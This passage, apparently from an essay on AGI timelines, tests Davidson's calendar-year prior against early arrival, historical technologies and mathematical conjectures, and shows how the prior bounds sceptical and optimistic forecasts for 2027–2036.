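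An early arrival would be much more informative. Under the prior, AGI has a 1 in 370 chance of arriving in 2027. If it does arrive then, the evidence would favor a forecaster who had given it a 20% chance over the prior by 74 to 1. We could therefore learn quickly that the calendar-year prior was a bad guide, but confirming that it was a good one would take decades.

We can also test the same rule on other technologies in hindsight. For powered flight, if we count from Cayley's sketch in 1799, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 26% chance of success by 1903 but only a 1 in 403 chance in 1903. For the atomic bomb, counting from 1930, it gives 4.8% by 1945. These results look poor, but they are weak evidence against the rule because we chose both cases knowing that they had succeeded. Park raises a similar problem with hindsight tests of construction forecasts, which cover only projects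 that were approved and completed.

One could fairly test Davidson's range of first-trial probabilities against a list of research goals written decades ago, before anyone knew which would succeed. Out of 100 such goals, a first-trial probability of 1/1000 predicts about 5 successes within 50 years, 1/300 predicts about 14, and 1/100 predicts about 34. These predictions differ enough that the list could show which part of the range fits best, but it would not show whether AGI is a typical goal.

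The conjecture data allow a rough check on the shape of Davidson's curve. If we use one virtual success and set his rule so that half of all conjectures are still open after 117 years, as AI Impacts found, the rule predicts that 33% will still be open after 234 years. The exponential curve that fits the data gives 25%. Older conjectures have therefore been resolved somewhat faster than the rule implies, perhaps because the number of mathematicians kept growing. If AGI is similar, its long absence should lower our estimates a little less than Davidson's framework implies.

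### Where the priors still help

We can use a prior to work out what a claim implies even if nobody can confirm the prior. Suppose a sceptic claims that past failures alone justify a forecast as low as a 0.1% chance of AGI between 2027 and 2036. If each calendar year counts as one trial, that forecast requires a first-trial probability of about 1 in 9,900. A sceptic who finds that too extreme must be relying on some belief about present AI systems, and should defend that belief instead.

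Alexander describes a related mistake among the weaker critics of Cotra's report, who concluded from her model's uncertainty that they had nothing to worry about. As Yudkowsky had pointed out, uncertainty also means that AGI could arrive earlier than the model predicts.

The same check applies to an optimist who gives AGI a 90% chance by the end of 2036. The calendar count allows at most about 12%, however easy AGI looked in 1956. To get from Davidson's central 2.6% to 90%, the optimist needs evidence about 340 times as probable if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky could both accept this use of the prior, because it doesn't rely on the outside view's success with railway budgets and it lets the optimist present the evidence.
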